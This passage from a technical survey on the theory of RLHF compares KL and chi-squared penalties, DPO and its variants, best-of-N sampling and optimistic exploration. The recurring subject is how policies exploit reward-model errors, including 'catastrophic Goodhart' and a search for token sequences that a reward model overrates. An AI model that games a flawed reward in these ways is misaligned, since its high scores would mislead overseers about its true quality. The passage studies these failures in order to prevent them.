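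where Z is the average of exp(r̂(y)/β) under the reference policy and makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, first solve for the score, which gives r̂(y) = β log(q(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π, q).

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so q is the best policy. The density ratios of q to the reference policy are exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z. If scores lie between 0 and R, then Z lies between 1 and exp(R/β), so no ratio exceeds exp(R/β). A response with the top score comes close to this limit if it is so rare under the reference policy that Z stays near 1. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

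The chi-squared penalty charges for the average density ratio C_avg(π) instead of the average logarithm:

E_π[r̂(y)] − (β/2)(C_avg(π) − 1).

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the exact solution:

w(y) = (r̂(y) − λ)/β if this is positive, and 0 otherwise,

where λ is again the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio now grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. If λ were below −β, every ratio would exceed 1, which is impossible, so no ratio exceeds 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11.

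In the earlier example with two responses, one was worth 1, and the other was worthless but had a score of 2 and a probability of 0.0001. The regret equals the probability of the worthless response:

| β | Regret with the KL penalty | Regret with the chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | above 0.9999 | 0.0021 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.10 |

At β = 0.1, always giving the worthless response raises the score by 1. The KL penalty for this is 0.1 × log 10,000, or about 0.92, so the switch still gives a net gain. The chi-squared penalty is about 500, which far exceeds the gain.

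### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the KL-regularized optimum also works backwards. Any policy is optimal for the reward β log w(y), up to a constant for each prompt, and comparisons do not depend on that constant. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to train a policy without a separate reward model. It puts the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and picks the policy that maximizes the sum of

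log σ(β log w(y₊) − β log w(y₋))

over all recorded pairs. Since DPO and RLHF start from the same objective, many researchers described them as equivalent. Song and colleagues show that they need different coverage.

For DPO, the data must cover all policies. Suppose there are three responses, the reference policy never gives the third, and the policy's implied reward is 0.01 too low for the other two. With β = 0.1, the policy gives each of those two e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, as often as the optimal policy does, and it gives the third response the remaining 9.5% of the time. The implied reward has a root-mean-square error of 0.01, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, and so is the regret on the penalized objective. The loss in true reward is smaller, at most 9.5% of the range of rewards. But with β = 0.01 and an implied reward that is 0.05 too low, the policy gives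 the third response more than 99% of the time.

RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model is bounded. Suppose no score exceeds R′ in absolute value. The optimized policy must do at least as well on the penalized learned objective as the reference policy, which pays no penalty. Its penalty can therefore be no larger than its gain in average score, which is at most 2R′. Hence

KL(π̂, π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

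When reward scores are bounded, the KL penalty keeps the learned policy within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. The data then need to cover only the policies in that range, which Song and colleagues call a KL ball. The regret on the penalized objective is of order C_ball times the root-mean-square error, where C_ball is the largest density ratio between any policy in the ball and the reference policy. Bounded scores are a realistic assumption because developers usually clip or normalize them. DPO's implicit score is β log w(y), where w(y) is the learned policy's density ratio to the reference policy. This score is unbounded because it can take any value on responses missing from the data.

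Covering a KL ball is still a strong condition. A ball of radius 10 includes policies that give one response 1% of the time even when that response's density ratio to the reference policy is e¹⁰⁰⁰. The exact optimum's density ratios cannot exceed exp(2R′/β), but this bound still grows exponentially with R′/β. Song and colleagues therefore conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty.

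DPO's weakness is that it applies the penalty only to recorded responses. Song and colleagues' remedy, *hybrid preference optimization* (HyPO), also applies it to the policy's own responses. Each training step works as follows:

1. The learner computes the DPO objective on a batch of recorded comparisons.
2. The current policy writes responses to some of the prompts.
3. The learner estimates the KL divergence from the probabilities of these responses under the current policy and the reference policy.
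4. It updates the policy to raise the DPO objective and lower the KL divergence.

HyPO adds on-policy sampling, but the new responses need no labels. It therefore gets no online feedback and cannot correct a mistake in the implied reward.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on the Reddit summarization task, with GPT-4 as the judge. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 42.2% with DPO to 46.4% with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1. With 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0. These are averages of three runs. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model still had a higher win rate, but requires training additional networks.

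### Why the chi-squared penalty fits the error

By the earlier change of measure, a root-mean-square error of ε on the training distribution becomes an average error of at most √C_avg(π) × ε on the responses of a policy π. The chi-squared penalty charges for the same quantity, C_avg(π), so it can cancel the overestimation term. If π̂ maximizes the penalized score, then for any comparator π,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ √C_avg(π) ε + (β/2) C_avg(π) + [√C_avg(π̂) ε − (β/2) C_avg(π̂)].

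The bracket is the only part that depends on the chosen policy. As C_avg(π̂) grows, the penalty eventually outgrows the square root, so the bracket never exceeds ε²/(2β). Setting β = ε/√C_avg(π) gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2√C_avg(π) ε.

This is a single-policy guarantee without explicit widths. The same steps fail for the KL penalty, because C_avg can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence. For example, a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 0.0001 has a KL divergence of 9.2 but a C_avg of 10,000.

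Huang and colleagues turned this argument into a training method, *chi-squared preference optimization*. To train on comparisons directly, as DPO does, they needed a formula for the reward that a policy implies. The chi-squared penalty alone doesn't provide one, because its optimum can give many responses a probability of zero, whatever their exact scores. They therefore added a KL penalty, which keeps every probability positive. The implied reward becomes

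β(w(y) + log w(y)),

up to a constant for each prompt. The algorithm is DPO with this expression in place of β log w(y), and with the difference between the two implied rewards clipped at twice the largest possible reward. The extra term makes extreme ratios expensive. With β = 0.1, a ratio of 22,000 corresponds to an implied reward of 1 under DPO but more than 2,000 here.

Their guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For n comparisons, a class of |Π| policies, rewards between 0 and R, and β tuned to the comparator, the regret is of order

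V e^(2R) × √(C_avg(π) log(|Π|/δ) / n),

where V bounds the differences in implied reward between responses. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model, whose choice probabilities reveal little about large reward gaps, and does not depend on β. The theorem also requires the class to contain the optimal policy under the combined penalty. The best β depends on C_avg(π), which the developer does not know for the best policy. Choosing β without that knowledge replaces √C_avg(π) with C_avg(π).

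### Why a larger KL weight is not enough

A developer could try to make the KL penalty safe by raising β. Huang and colleagues examine this with an example of one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives a response worth 0.5 with probability 1/2, a worthless one with probability just under 1/2, and two others with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One of the two rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, and the learner does not know which. The data miss both about 14% of the time, and the learner may then fit a reward function that swaps their values. No method can reliably find the best response here, but a good method should do as well as the policy that always gives the response worth 0.5, which has a density ratio of only 2.

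With the KL penalty, β must stay above about 1/(2 log n), or the policy will mostly give the wrong rare response. This restriction costs reward on other prompts. Add a second prompt with two equally common responses, which the reward model scores correctly. Any penalty makes the policy give the worse one some of the time, and the loss is greatest for a reward gap close to β. For n = 10,000, the losses are:

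| | β = 0.01 | β = 1/log n, or 0.109 |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, KL penalty | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| First prompt, chi-squared penalty | 0.0013 | 0.0002 |
| Second prompt (largest loss), KL penalty | 0.0028 | 0.030 |
| Second prompt (largest loss), chi-squared penalty | 0.0025 | 0.027 |

At β = 0.01, the chi-squared penalty does well on both prompts. The KL penalty needs the larger β, and its loss on the second prompt then shrinks only as 1/log n, so the developer has to square the number of comparisons to halve the loss. Huang and colleagues prove with a more elaborate construction that no choice of β fixes DPO. They also show that adding an imitation loss, as several teams had proposed, doesn't fix it unless the policy class satisfies a convexity condition that language models do not meet.

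DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its data, and this also happens in the four-response example. If β is below 1/(2 log n) and the data omit the two rare responses, DPO moves probability from every recorded response to an unrecorded one. Song and colleagues point out that this can be desirable. If the reward is linear in known features and the data contain only mediocre responses, lowering the probability of both may help the policy reach a better response outside the data. Whether it helps depends on how well the implied reward generalizes.

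Huang and colleagues compared their method with DPO on the summarization task, using a 1-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o as the judge. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | Win rate, chi-squared method | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
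| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The chi-squared method was much less sensitive than DPO to long training and a small β. However, the same β does not give both methods equally strong penalties, because the chi-squared method adds its chi-squared term to the KL term. At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, where DPO does best, the two methods did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore shows that the chi-squared method is easier to tune, but not that it produces a better policy than well-tuned DPO.

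### When greedy optimization is enough

Zhu and colleagues' example showed that simply maximizing a reward fitted by maximum likelihood can fail however many comparisons the learner has. But *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can use the fitted reward as it is, without widths or confidence sets, if it optimizes the KL-regularized objective. The result holds both for fixed data and for learning with fresh labels.

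With fixed data, the number of comparisons they require is

6η × e^(2η + 1) × C × log(|F|/δ) / α,

where η = 1/β, rewards lie between 0 and 1, |F| is the number of candidate reward functions, and α is the permitted regret. The coefficient C measures how well the data cover the reference policy, so it is 1 if that policy generated them. The number grows as 1/α, whereas the earlier bounds grew as 1/α².

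Wu and colleagues get this faster rate because they include the penalty in each policy's value and compare the learned policy with the best policy on this regularized objective. The formula β log Z − β KL(π, q), with the true reward in place of r̂, shows that a policy's regularized regret is β times its KL divergence from that best policy. Near the optimum, this divergence is quadratic in the reward error. For example, suppose two equally common responses have the same true reward, and β = 1. If the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher, the learned policy gives that response 52.5% of the time and has a regularized regret of 0.00125. Halving the error divides this regret by about four.

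The proof still has to relate errors on the policy's responses to errors on the data. Wu and colleagues do this using the fact that the density ratio of a KL-regularized optimum is at most e^η, which produces the exponential factor. For a million candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the formula requires about 200,000 comparisons at β = 1 but about 130 trillion at β = 0.1.

A large β keeps this number small, but the regularized optimum may then have much lower true reward than the best policy, π⋆. The gap can be of order β × KL(π⋆, π_ref). Suppose the best policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, so the KL is log 100. To guarantee that the gap is at most 0.1, β must be at most 0.1/log 100, or about 0.022. The factor e^(2η + 1) is then about 10⁴⁰.

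Wu and colleagues' result therefore does not contradict that of Huang and colleagues, who measure regret in true reward alone and do not accept a factor exponential in 1/β. Greedy optimization is efficient if the developer values the penalty itself and the penalty is fairly strong. But if true reward is the goal and the penalty is only a safeguard, Wu and colleagues' guarantee is too weak to be useful.

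Pessimism removes the exponential factor even on the regularized objective. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that pessimism achieves the same 1/α rate under single-policy coverage, with a requirement only polynomial in η. The paper extends the rate to the *forward* KL penalty, which averages the log ratio over the reference policy's responses instead of the new policy's. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) cites upper and lower bounds on the regularized regret, both linear in η. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* shows that a factor of the single-policy coefficient is unavoidable in the KL-regularized problem.

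The same paper proves that, for a family of penalties including chi-squared, regret on the regularized objective can be bounded without pessimism or any coverage condition. The chi-squared objective is quadratic in the density ratios, with the same curvature β everywhere, so an error in the scores can move the optimum only a limited distance. The regularized regret is at most ε²/(2β), with no density ratio in the bound. In the two-response example with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.002. The KL-regularized regret in the same example is about 1.26, which is larger than the loss in true reward because moving to the worthless response also increases the KL penalty.

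### Unbounded scores

The limit exp(R/β) is useful only if scores are bounded. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied unbounded scores in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as the true utility plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. If the scores of the reference policy's responses have a heavy upper tail, the average Z in the KL formula is infinite, and the penalized objective has no maximum.

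A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score at almost no KL cost. Suppose the policy gives responses with scores above t with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This adds at least about 1 to the average score. The KL cost depends on how rare such responses were under the reference policy:

| Probability of a score above t | KL cost for t = 1,000 | KL cost for t = 1,000,000 |
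|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.013 | 0.00003 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 0.99 | about 1 |

If utility has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy also has almost the same average utility, so its high score comes entirely from error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but training may not find them. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises utility without limit.

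They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found distributions close to normal. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models scored too highly. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny share of possible sequences, so worse ones may exist. Clipping the scores removes the problem, but where extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading, it can make the agent ignore huge gains and losses.

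Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed a decline in true reward, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on utility. In one of their examples, utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for responses with utility above 1 or below −1, and noisy for those in between. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from the noisy group, so selecting for them never raises expected utility much above 1, even though the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of utility.

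### Penalties as developers implement them

The guarantees so far assume that the learner computes the penalty exactly and that prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, drop both assumptions. They bound the gap between a policy's measured score and its true regularized value by the sum of three errors.

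The *reward shift error* is at most the root-mean-square error of the reward model times the square root of the average squared density ratio. This is the usual change of measure, except that the ratio includes prompts as well as responses. Suppose coding questions make up 1% of the labeled prompts and half of the prompts in use. Even if the policy has not changed, the shift in prompts can then multiply the error by √(0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99), or about 5, and a penalty on the policy's responses cannot reduce this factor.

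The *clipping error* comes from how developers estimate the KL divergence. They average log ratios over sampled responses, and often limit each one to between −τ and τ so that a few extreme samples do not destabilize training. With τ = 5, a response with a density ratio of 22,000 gets the same penalty as one with a ratio of 148. Clipping therefore weakens the penalty on the rarest responses, where the reward model is least reliable, and collecting more samples does not correct this.

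The *sampling error* comes from using finitely many prompts and responses. With 10,000 prompts, four responses per prompt, β = 0.1 and τ = 5, it is at most 0.044 with 95% probability. Using more responses per prompt could lower this bound only to about 0.03, because the bound also depends on the number of prompts.

### Picking the best of N samples

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy any further, through best-of-N sampling from the reference policy. The density ratio is then at most N, so the average overestimate is at most √N × ε. For rewards between 0 and R and a comparator with average ratio C, Huang, Block and colleagues bound the regret by a constant times

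R × C log(R/ε) / N + √N × ε,

provided that N is at least of order C log(R/ε). A larger N makes it more likely that the samples include a good response, so the first term shrinks. But it also makes it more likely that they include an overrated one. In the two-response example, the regret is the probability that the worthless response appears among the samples, which is 1% for N = 100, 10% for N = 1,000 and 63% for N = 10,000.

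The best N balances the two terms and gives a regret of order (R × C × ε² × log(R/ε))^(1/3). For R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.17, ignoring constants, while the chi-squared penalty gives √C × ε, or about 0.03. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better than order ε^(2/3) in general, however the developer chooses N. Best-of-N matches the chi-squared rate if the comparator's largest density ratio is small, not just its average.

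They also show how to apply the chi-squared penalty while sampling:

1. The algorithm draws N responses and scores them.
2. From these scores, it estimates the λ in the formula for the chi-squared optimum.
3. It draws new responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, (r̂(y) − λ)/β or zero.
4. It returns the first response it accepts, or an extra draw from the reference policy if it accepts none of N.

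This takes about R/β samples, up to a logarithmic factor, because the largest density ratio is at most 1 + R/β. The same procedure for the KL optimum could need exp(R/β) samples, or about 22,000 instead of 11 in the earlier calculation. The regret guarantee does not get worse as N grows, because β controls the regularization separately. In tests on grade-school math problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the new algorithm's accuracy leveled off.

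Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add random noise to each score before picking the highest, originally to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. With Gumbel noise, the distribution of the selected response approaches the KL-regularized optimum as N grows, with the noise scale acting as β. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed under the reference policy, the regret is of order √C × ε, as with the chi-squared penalty. This is consistent with the KL penalty's failures, because those involve a large error on a very rare response, and normally distributed errors almost never include one that large. But the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the inverse of the noise scale. For R = 1, C = 4 and ε = 0.1, the best scale is 0.05 and the exponential factor is about 3.6 billion.

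Huang, Block and colleagues prove that no algorithm that works from the reference policy and a learned reward can improve on the order √C × ε in the worst case. For any such algorithm, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the reference policy allows, there is a problem on which its regret is at least √C × ε / 4. If the best response has a reference probability of 0.0001 and the reward model's error is 0.02, this lower bound is 0.5.

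## Exploration: collecting the data that the policy will need

Pessimism and penalties both work with a fixed dataset, so neither can lead the learner to a good response if the data contain no information about it. A developer who can still collect labels can use *online feedback*, in which people rate or compare new responses from the current policy and the learner uses these labels to update the policy, much as DAgger did with an expert's actions.

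As the earlier two-option example showed, new labels correct overestimates but can leave an underestimate in place forever. For instance, the worthless response whose only rating was 2 has a learned reward of 0.67 on average after two more ratings, so the policy usually returns to the response worth 1.

Suppose a familiar response is worth 0.5 and has 10,000 ratings, while a new response is worth 1 but has a single rating of 0.2. A greedy policy always gives the familiar response, so the new one is never rated again and its score stays at 0.2.

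### The optimism argument

*Optimism* scores each response at the highest plausible reward, r̂ + b, where b is the same width that pessimism subtracts. With the earlier widths, the new response scores 0.2 + 3.19 = 3.39 and the familiar one about 0.53, so the learner tries the new one. As *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains, the learner earns a high reward if the optimistic score is right, and gets information that helps correct the score if it is wrong.

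Let y_t be the response that the learner picks in round t, and y⋆ the best one. If the widths are valid,

r(y⋆) ≤ r̂(y⋆) + b(y⋆) ≤ r̂(y_t) + b(y_t) ≤ r(y_t) + 2b(y_t).

The middle step holds because y_t has the highest optimistic score. The regret in round t is therefore at most 2b(y_t). Pessimism gave a similar bound with the comparator's width, which a fixed dataset cannot reduce. Here the bound uses the width of y_t, the response the learner is about to have labeled, and the label reduces that width.

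Suppose there are A responses, and the width of each is c/√n after n labels. Leaving aside the first try of each response, one that the learner picks N times adds at most

2c × (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N) ≤ 4c√N

to the cumulative regret, which is the total over all rounds. Over T rounds, the responses together add at most 4c√(AT). The average regret per round is then 4c√(A/T), and this is also the expected regret of a policy that the developer picks at random from the T rounds. No coverage coefficient appears, because the learner collects its own coverage. But the bound grows with the number of responses. For A = 100 and c = 4, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 takes about 2.6 million labels.

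For language models, the widths have to generalize across responses. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that rewards are linear in known features. The uncertainty of a new comparison is then the largest possible error on it, relative to the error on all the recorded comparisons. A lemma they cite implies that, with a regularization constant of 1, this uncertainty can exceed 0.5 at most 228 times for 10 features and about 94,000 times for 4,096, regardless of how many responses exist or how long the learner continues.

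### Coverability

A similar limit holds for environments with many steps, even without linear rewards. It depends on *coverability*, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*. The coverage coefficient compares policies with the data that a learner has. Coverability compares them with the best data that anyone could have:

C_cov = the minimum over all distributions μ of the largest ratio d(s, a; π) / μ(s, a) for any policy, state and action.

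The learner does not need such data or knowledge of μ. In the earlier maze, C_cov is at most 200.

A counting argument shows why it is enough for μ to exist. Every policy visits a case (s, a) with probability at most C_cov × μ(s, a). A case counts as new until past policies' probabilities of visiting it add up to that amount. The round in which it stops being new can add at most the same amount again, so the probabilities add up to at most 2C_cov × μ(s, a) over all rounds in which the case is new. Summing over all cases gives a bound of 2C_cov. In the maze, the expected number of encounters with new cases is therefore at most 400 for each step of the task, over the whole course of learning. Once a case is no longer new, past policies' probabilities of visiting it add up to at least the probability that the next policy will visit it in one run.

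Xie and colleagues use coverability to analyze an existing optimistic algorithm called GOLF, which repeats four steps:

1. The learner keeps every value function in its class that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation on the data so far.
2. It picks the one that predicts the highest return from the starting state.
3. It follows the policy that is greedy for this function for one run.
4. It adds the run to the data.

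If the total reward of a run is at most 1, the cumulative regret after T runs of H steps is of order H√(C_cov × T), up to logarithmic factors that include log|F|. The theorem still requires completeness.

Single-policy coverage has no such counterpart. Every environment has a distribution that covers its best policy, because that policy's own occupancy covers it with a ratio of 1. Even Chen and Jiang's tree has one, though finding its better leaf takes an exponential number of trials.

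Coverability also depends on which policies the learner considers. For a class of N policies, averaging their occupancies gives a ratio of at most N. If the learner considers every possible policy for a language model, C_cov equals the number of possible responses, which makes the guarantee useless.

### Comparing responses under a KL penalty

When people compare responses instead of rating them, the learner must choose two responses per prompt. Xiong and colleagues take them from two different policies. The main policy maximizes the fitted reward minus the KL penalty, with no bonus for uncertainty. A second policy, the *enhancer*, supplies the response for comparison. If the recorded data are diverse, the reference policy can serve as the enhancer. Otherwise, the enhancer is the policy whose responses are most uncertain relative to the main policy's, among those whose uncertainty is at least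 as large as the KL cost of moving away from the main policy.

With the reference policy as the enhancer, the theorem covers about d log d rounds of m comparisons each, where d is the number of features. The regularized regret of the best round's policy is of order √(d/m), plus a term that measures how poorly the old and new comparisons together cover the gap between the best policy and the reference. For 4,096 features, d log d is about 34,000 rounds, far more than developers complete when they collect new comparisons every week, as the Llama 2 team did.

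*Exploratory preference optimization* (XPO) instead adds optimism to DPO. Xie and colleagues first show why online DPO needs it. In online DPO, the current policy writes both responses, a labeler compares them, and the learner refits the policy to all comparisons so far. Suppose there are two responses and the reference policy almost never gives the better one. Both samples are then usually the worse one, and comparing it with itself teaches the learner nothing. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces up to round exp(1/(8β))/2 has a regularized regret of at least 1/8. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

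Always giving a response that is rare under the reference policy can still improve the KL-penalized objective. If the response has reference probability exp(−1/(2β)), always giving it incurs a penalty of 1/2, which is less than the gain if its reward is higher by 1. But at β = 0.05, the reference policy gives this response only once in 22,000 samples.

XPO changes two things. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference policy. The learner then picks the policy that minimizes

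α × Σ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ) − Σ log σ(β log w(y₊) − β log w(y₋)).

The first sum is the bonus, weighted by α, and the second is the DPO objective over all comparisons so far. The bonus lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already gives, which leaves more probability for others. In the two-response example, the DPO term has the same value for every policy as long as every comparison is between two copies of the ordinary response, so the bonus alone determines the policy. It moves the policy to the other response, and a labeler soon compares the two.

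This is a form of optimism because of the formula for the KL-regularized optimum, which implies

β log Z = r(ỹ) − β log w(ỹ).

The left side is the highest value any policy can reach on the regularized objective. For a given reward of ỹ, a lower probability of ỹ means a higher implied value. So the bonus selects, among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the one with the most optimistic implied reward.

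For rewards between 0 and R, the regularized regret after T comparisons is of order

(V + R) × e^(2R) × √(C_cov × log(|Π|T/δ) / T),

up to logarithmic factors, where V bounds the size of the implied reward β log w. The class must contain the best regularized policy, people must choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and actions must have predictable effects, as tokens do. C_cov is at most 2 when there are two responses, however rare the better one is, so the exponential dependence on 1/β disappears.

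The number of comparisons still grows exponentially with R. The factor e^(4R) is about 55 for R = 1 and 485 million for R = 5. The learner must also find the exact minimum of an objective that the bonus makes non-convex. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as β shrinks, which is when exploration is most needed.

### Optimism that compares the wrong responses

A comparison gives information only about the difference in reward between two responses, so an optimistic learner can correctly identify the uncertain responses and still learn nothing useful. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves this for two common sampling rules.

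The exploration rule in an algorithm called VPO favors responses whose reward is uncertain relative to a fixed *calibration policy*, but draws both responses from the current policy. Suppose response a₀ has reward 1 and responses a₁ and a₂ have reward 0. The calibration policy mostly gives a₀, while the initial policy gives all three equally often. With probability 4/9, the first comparison does not include a₀. The reward gaps between a₀ and the other two then remain uncertain, so the bonus favors a₁ and a₂. The learner keeps comparing them with each other, which does not reduce the uncertainty about either gap. With probability at least 0.16, the regret stays above 1/2 for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the learner's upper bound on the reward. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

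Comparing each new response with one from the reference policy, as XPO does, avoids this failure but can cause another. Suppose the reference policy almost always gives a worthless response, while two rare responses are worth 10 and 8. The worthless response beats the first about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 3,000, so the learner needs thousands of comparisons to find out which of the two is better. Li and Yan prove that the regret can stay above 0.01 for up to exp(r_max)/2 rounds, which is about 11,000 here. Their theorem guarantees this only with probability 1/64, but it shows that this rule cannot avoid some exponential dependence on the reward range. The result is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which contains the factor e^(2R).

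Their own rule compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and measures uncertainty relative to the current policy. As the policies improve, the learner compares good responses with each other, and the outcomes become informative. The cumulative regret is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with polynomial factors in the other parameters. For β = 0.02, the exponent is about 0.505, close to the usual √T. But the theorem covers a single prompt, and the bound grows with the square of the number of responses, so the result has little bearing on language models until someone extends it to rewards that generalize.

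Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compute the bonus from the recorded comparisons themselves. They represent each response by a frozen language model's internal features and each comparison by the difference z between two feature vectors. The width is

b(z) = c √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z), with V = λI + the sum of zzᵀ over past comparisons.

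For λ = 1 and a difference of length 1, the width is c before any comparison. After 99 comparisons in the same direction, it falls to 0.1c in that direction but remains c in a perpendicular one. The method outperformed other exploration methods on several benchmarks.

The proof that the widths are valid requires a reward linear in the features. The regret bound also assumes that the comparisons in every round spread over all feature directions, which exploration is partly meant to achieve. In practice, Zhang and colleagues rescale c so that a typical bonus stays the same size throughout training. The bonus then ranks comparisons by uncertainty but does not shrink overall as labels accumulate, although the optimism argument requires it to.

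### When ordinary sampling explores enough

Under a strong KL penalty, the learner needs no exploration bonus. Wu and colleagues prove that greedy optimization is enough for online feedback, as they do for fixed data. In each round, a labeler compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and the learner refits the reward and switches to the policy that is optimal for it under the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy produces every response at least e^(−1/β) times as often as the reference policy does. The learner therefore keeps sampling responses it underrates and eventually corrects their scores.

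The cumulative regularized regret grows only with log T. The regularized regret per round falls like 1/t because the squared reward error does, and 1/t sums to about log T over T rounds. However, the bound also contains the factor e^(1/β). After a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000, so if we ignore other factors, the logarithmic bound is smaller than a √T bound only if β is above about 0.23. At β = 0.02, the exponential factor is about 5 × 10²¹.

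On-policy data can also become more useful as the policy improves. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study a version of online DPO that collects a whole batch of comparisons from the current policy before each update. They assume policies that are linear in known features up to normalization. If a batch is large enough given the starting policy's coverage, the updated policy is closer to the target. All policies this close to the target cover it better, so the next batch is more informative. Their simplest bound on the coverage coefficient at distance r from the target is e^(2r), which is about 22,000 at r = 5 and about 7.4 at r = 1.

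Each round then reduces the error by a constant factor, so the total number of comparisons is of order C × log(1/ε), where C is the coverage threshold and ε is the final error. A learner that samples only from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. For C = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the totals are about 46,000 and 100 million, ignoring constants and the number of features. The fast phase cannot continue to arbitrarily small errors with the same batch size, because measuring a gap of ε takes at least on the order of 1/ε² noisy comparisons.

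This is consistent with the failure of online DPO in the two-response example, where a batch has to be exponentially large before it is likely to contain the better response. Kim and colleagues' result applies once batches are that large. They also describe a sampler that avoids the dependence on coverage. Before training, it uses the known features to choose a set of comparisons that together are informative in every direction. Combining these with on-policy samples gives convergence in two rounds.

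### Losing coverage under a correct reward

Kim and colleagues assume that each update reaches the exact minimum of its objective. Actual training moves toward that minimum in small gradient steps, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that the policies along the way can have much worse coverage than either the starting policy or the target. They call this *coverage collapse* and measure coverage by one over the probability of giving a best response, averaged over prompts.

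Their theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic method for raising expected reward by gradient steps. The reward is correct, the gradients are exact, and each response has its own parameter, so neither reward-model error nor sampling noise affects the result. The starting policy gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. During training, that probability can become exponentially small in 1/√ε, where ε is the developer's target regret, even though expected reward rises at every step. Raising the probability again then takes an exponential number of steps, because REINFORCE weights each response by its current probability.

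A single step with three responses shows how this can start:

| | Best | Good | Worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probability before the step | 17.00% | 70.00% | 13.00% |
| Change in the parameter, before the learning rate | +0.034 | +0.070 | −0.104 |
| Probability after a step with learning rate 0.2 | 16.97% | 70.40% | 12.63% |

The change in each parameter is the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.8 here. The good response's parameter increases more than the best one's because the good response is more common. The average reward rises to 0.803 while the best response becomes slightly rarer. The best response soon recovers in this small example, but in the theorem's construction it keeps getting rarer until it has almost vanished.

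A KL penalty toward the starting policy does not prevent the collapse. For the policy to get within ε of the best reward, the penalty coefficient β has to be of order ε, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after coverage has collapsed. Best-of-N sampling from the starting policy avoids this problem. If the starting policy produces the best response with probability one in six, 25 samples include it 99% of the time.

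Huang and colleagues' remedy is to use a stronger penalty and repeatedly reset the reference policy to the most recent policy. If the learner solves each stage exactly, the policy after t stages is proportional to

π_base(y) × exp(t × r(y)/β),

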